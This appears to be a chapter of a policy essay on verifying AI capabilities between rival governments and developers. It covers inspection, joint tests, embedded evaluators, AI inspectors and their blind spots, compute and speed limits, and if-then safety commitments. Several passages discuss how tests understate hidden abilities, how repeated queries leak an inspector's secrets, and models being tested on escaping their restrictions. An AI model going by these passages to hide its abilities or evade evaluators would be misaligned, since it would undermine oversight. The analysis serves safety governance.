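Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, model this problem with three countries and find that the countries do better when they negotiate before they learn how the benefits will be distributed among them. Payments between countries can solve the problem in principle, but they are hard to arrange when the losing side wants compensation for giving up a military advantage.

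Learning can weaken an agreement even if every country benefits equally. Suppose ten countries can each pay 1 to reduce a shared risk. Each country that pays brings every country a benefit of either 0.15 or 0.45, with equal probability. No country would act alone, because it would pay 1 for a benefit of at most 0.45. But a group will act if the combined benefit to its members covers the cost.

If the benefit is 0.45, a group of three is large enough. Its members stay because if one left, the other two would stop acting. Everyone else does better by staying out, since they get the benefit without acting. If the benefit is 0.15, the group needs seven members. If nobody knows which value is correct, everyone goes by the average of 0.30, and the group needs four.

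| When the countries learn the benefit | Countries that act if it is low | Countries that act if it is high | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Before joining | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| After joining, before acting | 0 | 3 | 5.25 |

Learning early lowers the total gain because fewer countries take part when action matters most. Learning after joining lowers it further because the only stable group has three members, who act only if the benefit turns out to be high. All three totals are far below the average of 20 that the countries would gain if all ten always acted.

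Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, analyse this kind of model and find that learning generally reduces the total gain an agreement can achieve. In the example, learning can still help for some values because the number of countries has to be rounded to a whole number. The example also doesn't let countries decide that the limit isn't worth having, although being able to decide this is one of the main reasons to want more information.

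There are fewer leading AI developers than countries that pollute the climate, so free-riding may be less of a problem. If only two governments matter and the agreement fails without both, neither can stay out and rely on the other's restraint. But a government that stays out of an AI agreement can take the lead as well as benefit from the others' restraint, and it might cause the disaster they are trying to prevent.

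*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) compares early and late agreements in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. Under a windfall clause, firms promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. The clause takes effect only if every firm signs. Since the winner keeps less and the loser shares in the benefits, the firms have less reason to cut corners on safety.

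Suppose again that two firms have strengths between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. If they promise to give away all the winnings, and both value the donations at 70% of what winning would be worth to them, neither gains by beating the other, so both choose full safety and get 0.7. Without the promise, they would average 0.44 if neither knew its strength, so both have reason to commit before they learn their strengths.

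Once both firms know their strengths, the average without a clause falls to about 0.28, so on average they have even more to gain from signing. But the stronger firm no longer cares about the average. In about 32% of races, its lead is more than 0.63, and it would get more than 0.7 by refusing. In about 14%, its lead is at least 0.9, so it can win with no risk and would reject any promise to give its winnings to causes it values less.

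Bova and colleagues find that learning their strengths often makes more versions of the clause acceptable to the firms, and that firms rarely want to abandon a clause they have signed. In this example, the stronger firm would quite often want to abandon it, but mostly in the less dangerous races. Whenever its lead is more than 0.63, its safety level would be above 0.7 even without the clause. The clause helps most when the firms are nearly level, and in those races both still want it after they learn their strengths.

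## What inspection can add when nobody has the answer

An inspector can't learn from a developer's files what the developer never discovered, such as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. But the inspector can run new tests and check whether the developer is doing what it promised.

### Three jobs for an inspector

An inspector's most familiar job is to pass on what one party already knows. This requires documents, test scores and frank conversations with staff. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR received internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

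This access lets an inspector judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of a later Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

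Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Even if it closes that gap fully, the evaluators will still share Anthropic's own uncertainty about those systems.

To add to what the developer knows, an inspector needs access to the model itself, a large computing budget and the freedom to try methods the developer hasn't tried. The inspector may also need to retrain a copy of the model, since a little extra training can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. This work can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

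Inspectors can still check what a developer did, such as whether it ran a test, started a training run or paused one. They need records of how the developer used its chips, but they don't need to see test scores. Knowing whether a test took place can matter more than knowing its results, because suspicion of a secret test can be enough to lead to conflict.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches how inspection could work for training runs. The United States and China would declare every run above an agreed amount of computing power. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat would compare with inventories of chips. A secret test would be harder to spot than a large training run because it usually needs far less computing power.

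| Job | Access the inspector needs | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on what a developer knows | Files, scores and staff | Whether a claim fits the evidence | Anything the developer doesn't know |
| Find out something new | The model, computing power and time | That the model has an ability | Whether a better method would reveal more |
| Observe conduct | Chip records and visits to sites | Whether a declared run or test took place | What the model can do, and what happened at unknown sites |

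### What remained uncertain after one inspection

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

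Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. So on this measure the private data raised the estimate by 0.2, much less than the choice of method can change it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

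METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to put it together. Both groups had looked at the same files.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A treaty that required a pause at such a threshold would have been hard to apply here, even with an honest developer and a well-informed inspector.

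Outsiders learned less than METR did because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which a rival government might not do.

### How a joint test would work

In a joint test, the parties design and run the test together and get the results at the same time. Two governments might use one to find out whether either side's best model has crossed a danger threshold for hacking.

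If each side wrote half of the test tasks, each model should face only the other side's half, because a developer could train its model on its own tasks beforehand. The developers would also have to lock their models before anyone revealed the tasks. Each could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and inspectors could check it after the test. A match would show that the developer hadn't swapped the model, but not that it had entered its best one.

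Next, the parties would agree on how much effort goes into each test: the computing budget, the number of attempts, the harness, and whether testers may retrain the model. Without these rules, each side could make its own model look weak by testing it badly.

Custody of the model is difficult because anyone who can copy the weights can steal it. The test could run on the owner's machines under observation, or at a secure site that neither side controls alone. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, calls for infrastructure that allows thorough testing while preventing model theft. It also lists some risk evaluations and verification methods as areas where competitors could gain by cooperating, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

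Both governments would then see the results at the same time, with a stated range of error. If a model succeeds in 24 of 200 independent attempts, its success rate is 12%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17%. If it fails in all 300 attempts, the testers can be about 95% confident that its true success rate with the methods they used is below 1%.

Like the public trial of A's system, a joint test would give neither side a private advantage. It would also produce evidence that neither government could get by reading the other's files.

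### Where a joint test breaks down

The confidence interval covers only chance variation, not the elicitation gap, so the result is still a lower bound. The parties could get some idea of the gap by giving a second team ten times the budget and seeing how much the score rises. If it rises from 12% to 14%, they have some reason to think they are near the limit. If it rises to 50%, they know the first result was far too low and the second may be too.

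Two governments can agree on a bad method. If they had chosen ARC Prize's Standard harness for Astra because it treats all models equally, both would have badly underestimated the model. Each government also has a reason to argue for weak methods if it expects the test to lead to limits on its own model.

Secret work can also undo the benefits of a joint test. A developer might rehearse with similar tasks beforehand, or privately try a better harness afterwards, and its rival would have to wonder what it had found. A joint test therefore works best when inspectors can also observe the developers' conduct, at least between the test and the deal.

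Some tests produce dangerous knowledge. A thorough hacking test may produce working attacks on real software, and a test of biological abilities may produce instructions that neither side should have. The methods can be as sensitive as the results. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions from METR's study by saying that disclosing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

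A test of both sides' models also shows who is ahead, which can make a race more dangerous. The parties could agree to announce only whether each model is above or below the threshold. Neither would then learn the size of the lead if both models are below, but if only one is above, the announcement still shows which party is ahead.

METR faced a mild version of this problem in early 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and received a private report before METR published its overall findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. Those terms helped persuade four rivals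 to take part, but a government would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that let parties withdraw in secret.

### Precedents from nuclear testing

Nuclear powers have worked together on technical questions that none of them could answer alone. In July and August 1958, experts from Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. The hardest part was telling underground explosions from earthquakes, and their evidence on such explosions came mainly from one American test, Rainier, in 1957.

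The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to investigate.

The agreement didn't last. The United States carried out more underground tests that October, and by January 1959 it was arguing that the network would be much less effective than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators at first refused to reopen the findings. The new data concerned a real gap in everyone's knowledge, but the United States had collected it alone and presented it in the middle of a negotiation.

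By early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than results from seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

The Group of Scientific Experts, which an international disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976, worked more patiently. Its members ran worldwide trials of seismic monitoring that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its verification system used concepts the group had developed. Daley takes this as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement, but warns that two decades is too long for AI. He suggests short cycles of tests that governments and laboratories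 can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

The closest precedent for a joint test is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. The strength of the seismic waves depends partly on the surrounding rock, so American estimates of Soviet tests were open to dispute.

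On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada. On 14 September, American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Both sides took measurements with seismometers and with instruments placed in the ground close to each explosion. The two countries signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

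In 1988, each host had a good idea of how large its own explosion was, so the experiment could show how accurate the instruments were. AI developers can't usually check their tests this way because nobody knows a model's true ability. The nearest equivalent is a model with an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden. Two governments could exchange such models, see how much of the hidden ability each side's testers recover, and use the results to estimate the tests' error. The estimate would probably be too low, because deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to recover than ones that developers have missed.

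Another difference is that the rock under a test site barely changes over the life of a treaty. A government that learns how seismic waves travel under Semipalatinsk can use the result for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, and testers may need new methods for the next one.

### Joint and pre-release tests of AI

Government institutes have begun to test AI models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. For a pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They examined its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. Members ran further exercises in 2025, including one on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help.

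These exercises let testers find out why two institutes get different results from the same model. But using a public model avoids most of the difficulties of a test between rivals. Nobody has to guard the weights, and the results don't reveal a secret lead.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested unreleased models with their developers' consent. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The institutes compared the models with earlier ones on hacking, biology and software tasks, and noted that they had limited time and resources. Their work passed on what the companies knew and added new evidence. But the two governments were allies, so it provides little evidence about whether rivals could run such a test.

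Even a good test of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may come from a company's internal use of a model, long before release.

### Embedded evaluators

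In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun doing this with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly question any redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

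OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI hopes the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", in a passage quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Finding such failures would provide new evidence rather than check what OpenAI already knows.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Main limits |
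|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training data | Staff conversations mostly limited to people OpenAI has approved |
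| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that is only used internally | No published results on internal-only models |

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These terms affect what each inspection can settle. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the promise made in September. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only results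 for released models.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Restricting access to messages and employees makes it harder to observe conduct, since a test that nobody wrote up might appear only in messages or in someone's memory. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

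Some evaluators also have other business with the companies they inspect. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator even though the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such arrangements.

A bigger limitation for a bargain over capabilities is that OpenAI's first assessments are about alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend and whether the company would notice if they didn't. The assessments aren't designed to find the most a model could do with the best possible methods. A rival government that read all the reports could learn a lot about the company's safety practices and still not know whether OpenAI's models had crossed a danger threshold.

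### AI systems as inspectors

Human inspectors can try only a small share of the ways to use a model. AI systems could test thousands of prompts and harnesses and read more records than any human team could finish. They might also protect secrets. For example, two governments could let an AI system examine both sides' models, allow it to report only whether either model is above an agreed threshold, and then delete everything else it had seen.

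An early example of AI-assisted inspection is discouraging. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them as saying that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

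Later models may do better, and the three investigators had little time. But even a more capable inspector may share the blind spots of the model it examines, especially if both come from the same developer or were trained on similar data. Land's puzzle system ran this risk because GPT-5.2 had produced most of the attempts it judged.

Suppose 20% of dangerous abilities are of a kind an AI inspector can never find, and each independent search has a 5% chance of finding any given one of the rest.

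| Number of searches | Chance of finding the ability with no blind spot | Chance with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 74% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Beyond 200 searches, running the inspector longer adds almost nothing. A human team that finds only 30% of dangerous abilities but misses different ones than the inspector does would raise the share found from 80% to 86%. A different AI model could help in the same way if its blind spots differ from the inspector's.

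Limiting the inspector to an agreed finding also works less well if the inspector can answer repeatedly. Suppose a model's score is a whole number from 0 to 100. Someone allowed to ask whether the score is above any chosen level can find the exact score with seven questions by halving the remaining range each time. Daley therefore proposes testing how much a monitoring system leaks when people repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. He cites research that reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but adds that nobody has shown it would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

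Both governments would also have to trust the inspector. If A built it, B might suspect that it would hide A's abilities or remember B's secrets, and neither side can check by reading the model's weights. Each government could supply its own inspector, and they could accept a finding only when both inspectors agree. That would make the result harder to rig, but two inspectors trained in similar ways could still make the same mistake.

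## Agreements that do not depend on knowing capabilities

Even after good inspection, two governments may be unsure what their AI systems can do, and they may have to make a deal anyway. If one later learns that it is stronger than it thought, it may regret the terms it accepted.

### When the facts emerge after the deal

In the dispute between A and B, A accepted 0.4 of the prize when neither side knew whether A's chance of winning was 0.3 or 0.7. If A later learns that its AI system works, fighting becomes worth 0.6 to A, so it has a reason to abandon the deal.

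| What both sides know | Least A will accept | Most B will give |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the system | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The system works | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The system doesn't work | 0.2 | 0.4 |

No fixed share would be acceptable to both sides under both findings, because the last two ranges don't overlap. A fixed share can work only if A's two possible chances of winning differ by no more than the two sides' combined loss from conflict, which is 0.2. If those chances were 0.45 and 0.55, both sides would accept an even split whatever they learned.

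The governments could instead agree in advance that A gets 0.6 if the system works and 0.2 if it doesn't. These terms average 0.4, the same as the original deal, and neither side gains by fighting once both know whether the system works. But they remove most of the insurance that a fixed share provides, since A now gets less if its system fails. The governments could keep some of that insurance by giving A 0.4 rather than 0.2 in that case, but B would want something in return.

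Contingent terms work only if both sides can check the finding. If only A knows the finding, A will claim the system works even if it doesn't. Someone may also have to enforce the terms, especially if one side has to make payments for years.

This is the commitment problem, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power it takes to cause a war. If war destroys a fraction d of what is in dispute, a sufficiently patient state will attack when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than:

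d / (1 − d)

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the limit is 25 percentage points. Powell finds a similar limit for disputes over sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Computing power is probably one of these, because a government that gives some up may be in a weaker position in the next negotiation.

A discovery about A's system is less dangerous than a foreseeable rise in A's power because the discovery could favor either side. If both sides will see the result and can renegotiate, B can expect to keep either 0.4 or 0.8, an average of 0.6. Fighting now is worth only 0.4, so B has no reason to attack before the result is known. But if both sides expect A's AI to improve much faster than B's, even if they are uncertain about the details, B faces the problem that Powell describes.

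Often there is no finding about capability that both sides could check. They can instead tie their agreement to something easier to observe, or decide in advance who has to be careful while the facts are unclear.

### Limits on training compute

Governments could limit what goes into an AI system instead of what it can do. Daley thinks the most straightforward approach is to monitor training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power, so monitors could find evidence of one before the model was finished, without needing to know what the model could do.

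The main weakness of a fixed limit on computing is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, gives an example in which developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the limit would achieve as much after two years as a run nine times as large would have at the start.

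The governments could lower the limit by two thirds each year to compensate, but they would have to know how fast efficiency was improving. If efficiency doubled each year, the effective size of the largest legal run would fall by 70% over three years. If it quadrupled each year, the effective size would grow to about 2.4 times what it was. So even without having to agree on what a model could do, the governments would still have to agree on how much capability a given amount of computing could produce.

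Training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing at the time of use. Poetiq's software, for example, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 by 23 points without a new training run. Governments could limit this computing too, but they would then have to monitor much more ordinary commercial activity. A developer might also split a large training run between several companies or countries, making it harder for monitors to add up the total.

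### A limit on speed

A developer can also limit how soon it uses a new model to build the next one. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). He said the wait could get longer over time. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models.

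The table shows how many generations of models a developer could build in a year if it did no work on the next model during the wait. The building times are invented.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 20 days | 18.3 | 10.7 | 3.3 |

As development speeds up, a fixed wait has a larger effect and a fixed limit on training compute has a smaller one. A 14-day wait per generation reduces the number of generations a developer can build in a year by about a tenth if each takes 120 days to build, and by about two fifths if each takes 20.

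The developer could reduce the slowdown by continuing to work with its older models during the wait, or by making each new generation a bigger improvement. Rediff reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said the limit would need a way to be verified. Inspectors would have to establish that nobody had used the new model for research too early, which is harder than counting chips. An evaluator with access to usage records might be able to confirm this inside one company, but a rival government would also worry about work in places the evaluator couldn't see.

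### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer or government promises to take a particular action if a test gives a particular result. This makes it easier for people who disagree about the future to reach a deal. Suppose two governments would each lose 10 units of value from a pause. One thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will reach the danger threshold within two years, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance. The first might refuse to pause now, but its expected loss from promising to pause at the threshold is only 1 unit. The second gets a promise that it thinks will probably lead to a pause.

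*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a good commitment as one in which the developer chooses one measure of risk and another of how well its safeguards work. If the risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level, and the developer must pause if it can't achieve this.

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

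OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking ability shows what a trigger can lead to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model it rated Critical for hacking, to a small group of vetted customers. Reaching the threshold led to delays, tighter security and restricted access, but didn't stop OpenAI from building or selling such models.

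### Disputes about whether the trigger has been met

An if-then commitment needs a precisely defined condition. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk for hacking. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to add the safeguards its own rules required against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). OpenAI replied that the rules required these safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability.

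A model may have an ability that it hasn't demonstrated, so the dispute was partly about who should bear the uncertainty. OpenAI treated the lack of a demonstration as a reason not to apply the safeguards. A government would probably want the safeguards applied anyway, at least to a rival's models.

Anthropic tries to deal with this uncertainty by including forecasts in its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, with automated research plausibly a major cause.

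On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

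Anthropic would have had trouble deciding from measurements alone, because METR's estimate of the acceleration was too imprecise to show whether the pace of progress had doubled. The cause is also uncertain. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), researchers estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research.

A forecast lets a developer act before it has built a dangerous model, but an inspector can't check a forecast the way they can check a test score. This matters little when a company volunteers for stricter rules. But under a treaty, a government that wanted to avoid a pause could say it expected slower progress, and its rival might be unable to prove that this was a lie.

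### Promises that a developer can rewrite

Even a clear trigger is of little use if the developer can change the rules when it is close to being met. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. A rival can't safely make concessions in return for a promise that the other side can change alone. This is a problem even though the new rules might be stricter, and a company should be able to improve its policy when it learns something important.

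In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the new policy means it wouldn't stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments because the company can change it at any time.

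Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on its competitors. It aims to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition depends on rivals' conduct, which inspectors can observe more easily than models' capabilities.

Other companies' promises are also hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly before Anthropic's rewrite could have affected the results. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Fines could also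 encourage companies to promise less.

### How a safety margin works

Since tests usually miss some of a model's ability, a sensible agreement would require precautions well before a measured score reached the danger threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60, and tests fall short of the true score by 5, 10 or 20 points with equal probability. A model that scores 45 then has a true score of 50, 55 or 65, so there is a one-in-three chance that it is dangerous, even though its measured score is 15 points below the threshold.

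This assumes that every true score in the relevant range was equally likely before the test (a flat prior). It also assumes the shortfall doesn't depend on how capable the model is. If the testers had initially thought a true score of 65 was half as likely as either 50 or 55, the chance of danger would be 20%. If they had thought it twice as likely, the chance would be 50%.

| Measured score | Possible true scores | Chance that the model is dangerous |
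|---|---|---|
| 39 | 44, 49 or 59 | 0% |
| 40 | 45, 50 or 60 | 33% |
| 45 | 50, 55 or 65 | 33% |
| 50 | 55, 60 or 70 | 67% |
| 55 | 60, 65 or 75 | 100% |

If the agreement requires precautions at a measured score of 40, it will never miss a dangerous model, but precautions at that score will come too early two times in three. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model would be more than twice as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution. The early trigger would be easy to justify if the precaution is a pause that delays work by a few weeks. If the pause lets a rival take the lead, governments may disagree strongly about how the harm of an unnecessary pause compares with the harm of missing a dangerous model.

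The guarantee also depends on knowing the most that a test could understate a model's ability. If a better harness could raise the score by 30 points, a model with a measured score of 35 might already be dangerous. One of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 was about 80 points too low because of the harness. If a hacking test could be that far off on a 100-point scale, even a score of zero wouldn't rule out danger, so a margin based on that test would be useless.

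A margin also has to cover improvements between tests. If models could gain up to 6 points before the next test, the trigger in the example would have to fall from 40 to 34. Anthropic's early policy included a similar buffer, meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several attempts by the model. Anthropic thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low, but the case shows that a developer may adopt a precise margin without being able to measure it.

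### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

An agreement can also require a developer to show that proceeding is safe. If the evidence is unclear, the developer has to wait or add safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each took roughly this approach when they couldn't rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, similar to what its policy would have required for a model above the threshold. Publishing the report made the decision about the threshold matter less.

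Developers can use a safety case to set out their reasons and evidence for thinking that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues distinguish cases that rely on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from cases that rely on safeguards working even if it has them. Cases based on safeguards are more useful when nobody knows what a model can do, because they don't require anyone to prove that an ability is absent.

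OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's frontier models without live internet access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their restrictions. But this evidence still depends partly on capability, because a model better at hacking than the test models might find an escape they missed.

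The standard of proof makes a large difference. Suppose an agreement allows release only if the chance of danger is below 5%. For the earlier model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, a clean result would be enough only if the tests would reveal the danger more than 92% of the time. Few developers could show that their tests were this reliable, so most would also need strong safeguards.

A burden of proof gives developers a reason to learn more about their models, because a developer that doesn't test can't proceed. A duty to disclose, by contrast, can discourage testing because a bad result harms the developer. Under a burden of proof, developers still have a reason to choose tests that their models will pass, so someone else has to decide whether the tests are good enough.

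That decision may be the hardest part of the agreement. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good evidence, and recommends that third parties judge their arguments. Two rival governments would have to agree on who those third parties are and on a standard of proof. If they set the standard too high, the rule would amount to a ban. If each government judged its own developers, each might suspect the other of accepting weak arguments.

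### Notice of large training runs

Governments that can't agree on any limit may still agree to warn each other. The declarations of large training runs that Daley proposes would provide this warning even if the United States and China both continued to develop AI. Each country would then be less likely to be surprised by a sudden advance or to rush its own work for fear of a secret project.

Daley thinks this is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead would last. A government that expected a short lead to give it a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rival. Shared uncertainty about what the next model will do may therefore make both governments more willing to agree to give notice, since neither knows whether secrecy would gain it much.

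A rival has little time to respond if a warning arrives after a developer has trained and copied a model. Daley proposes monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start with more inspections and could extend to a loss of market access. A rival that receives notice of a run learns only that it is happening. If the run produces a model with an unexpected ability, the rival may learn this no sooner than it would have without the agreement.

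### Scheduled revision

The parties will probably have to change whatever terms they choose, so a treaty that took years to amend would quickly become outdated. Anthropic released five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two capability thresholds since the previous report, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

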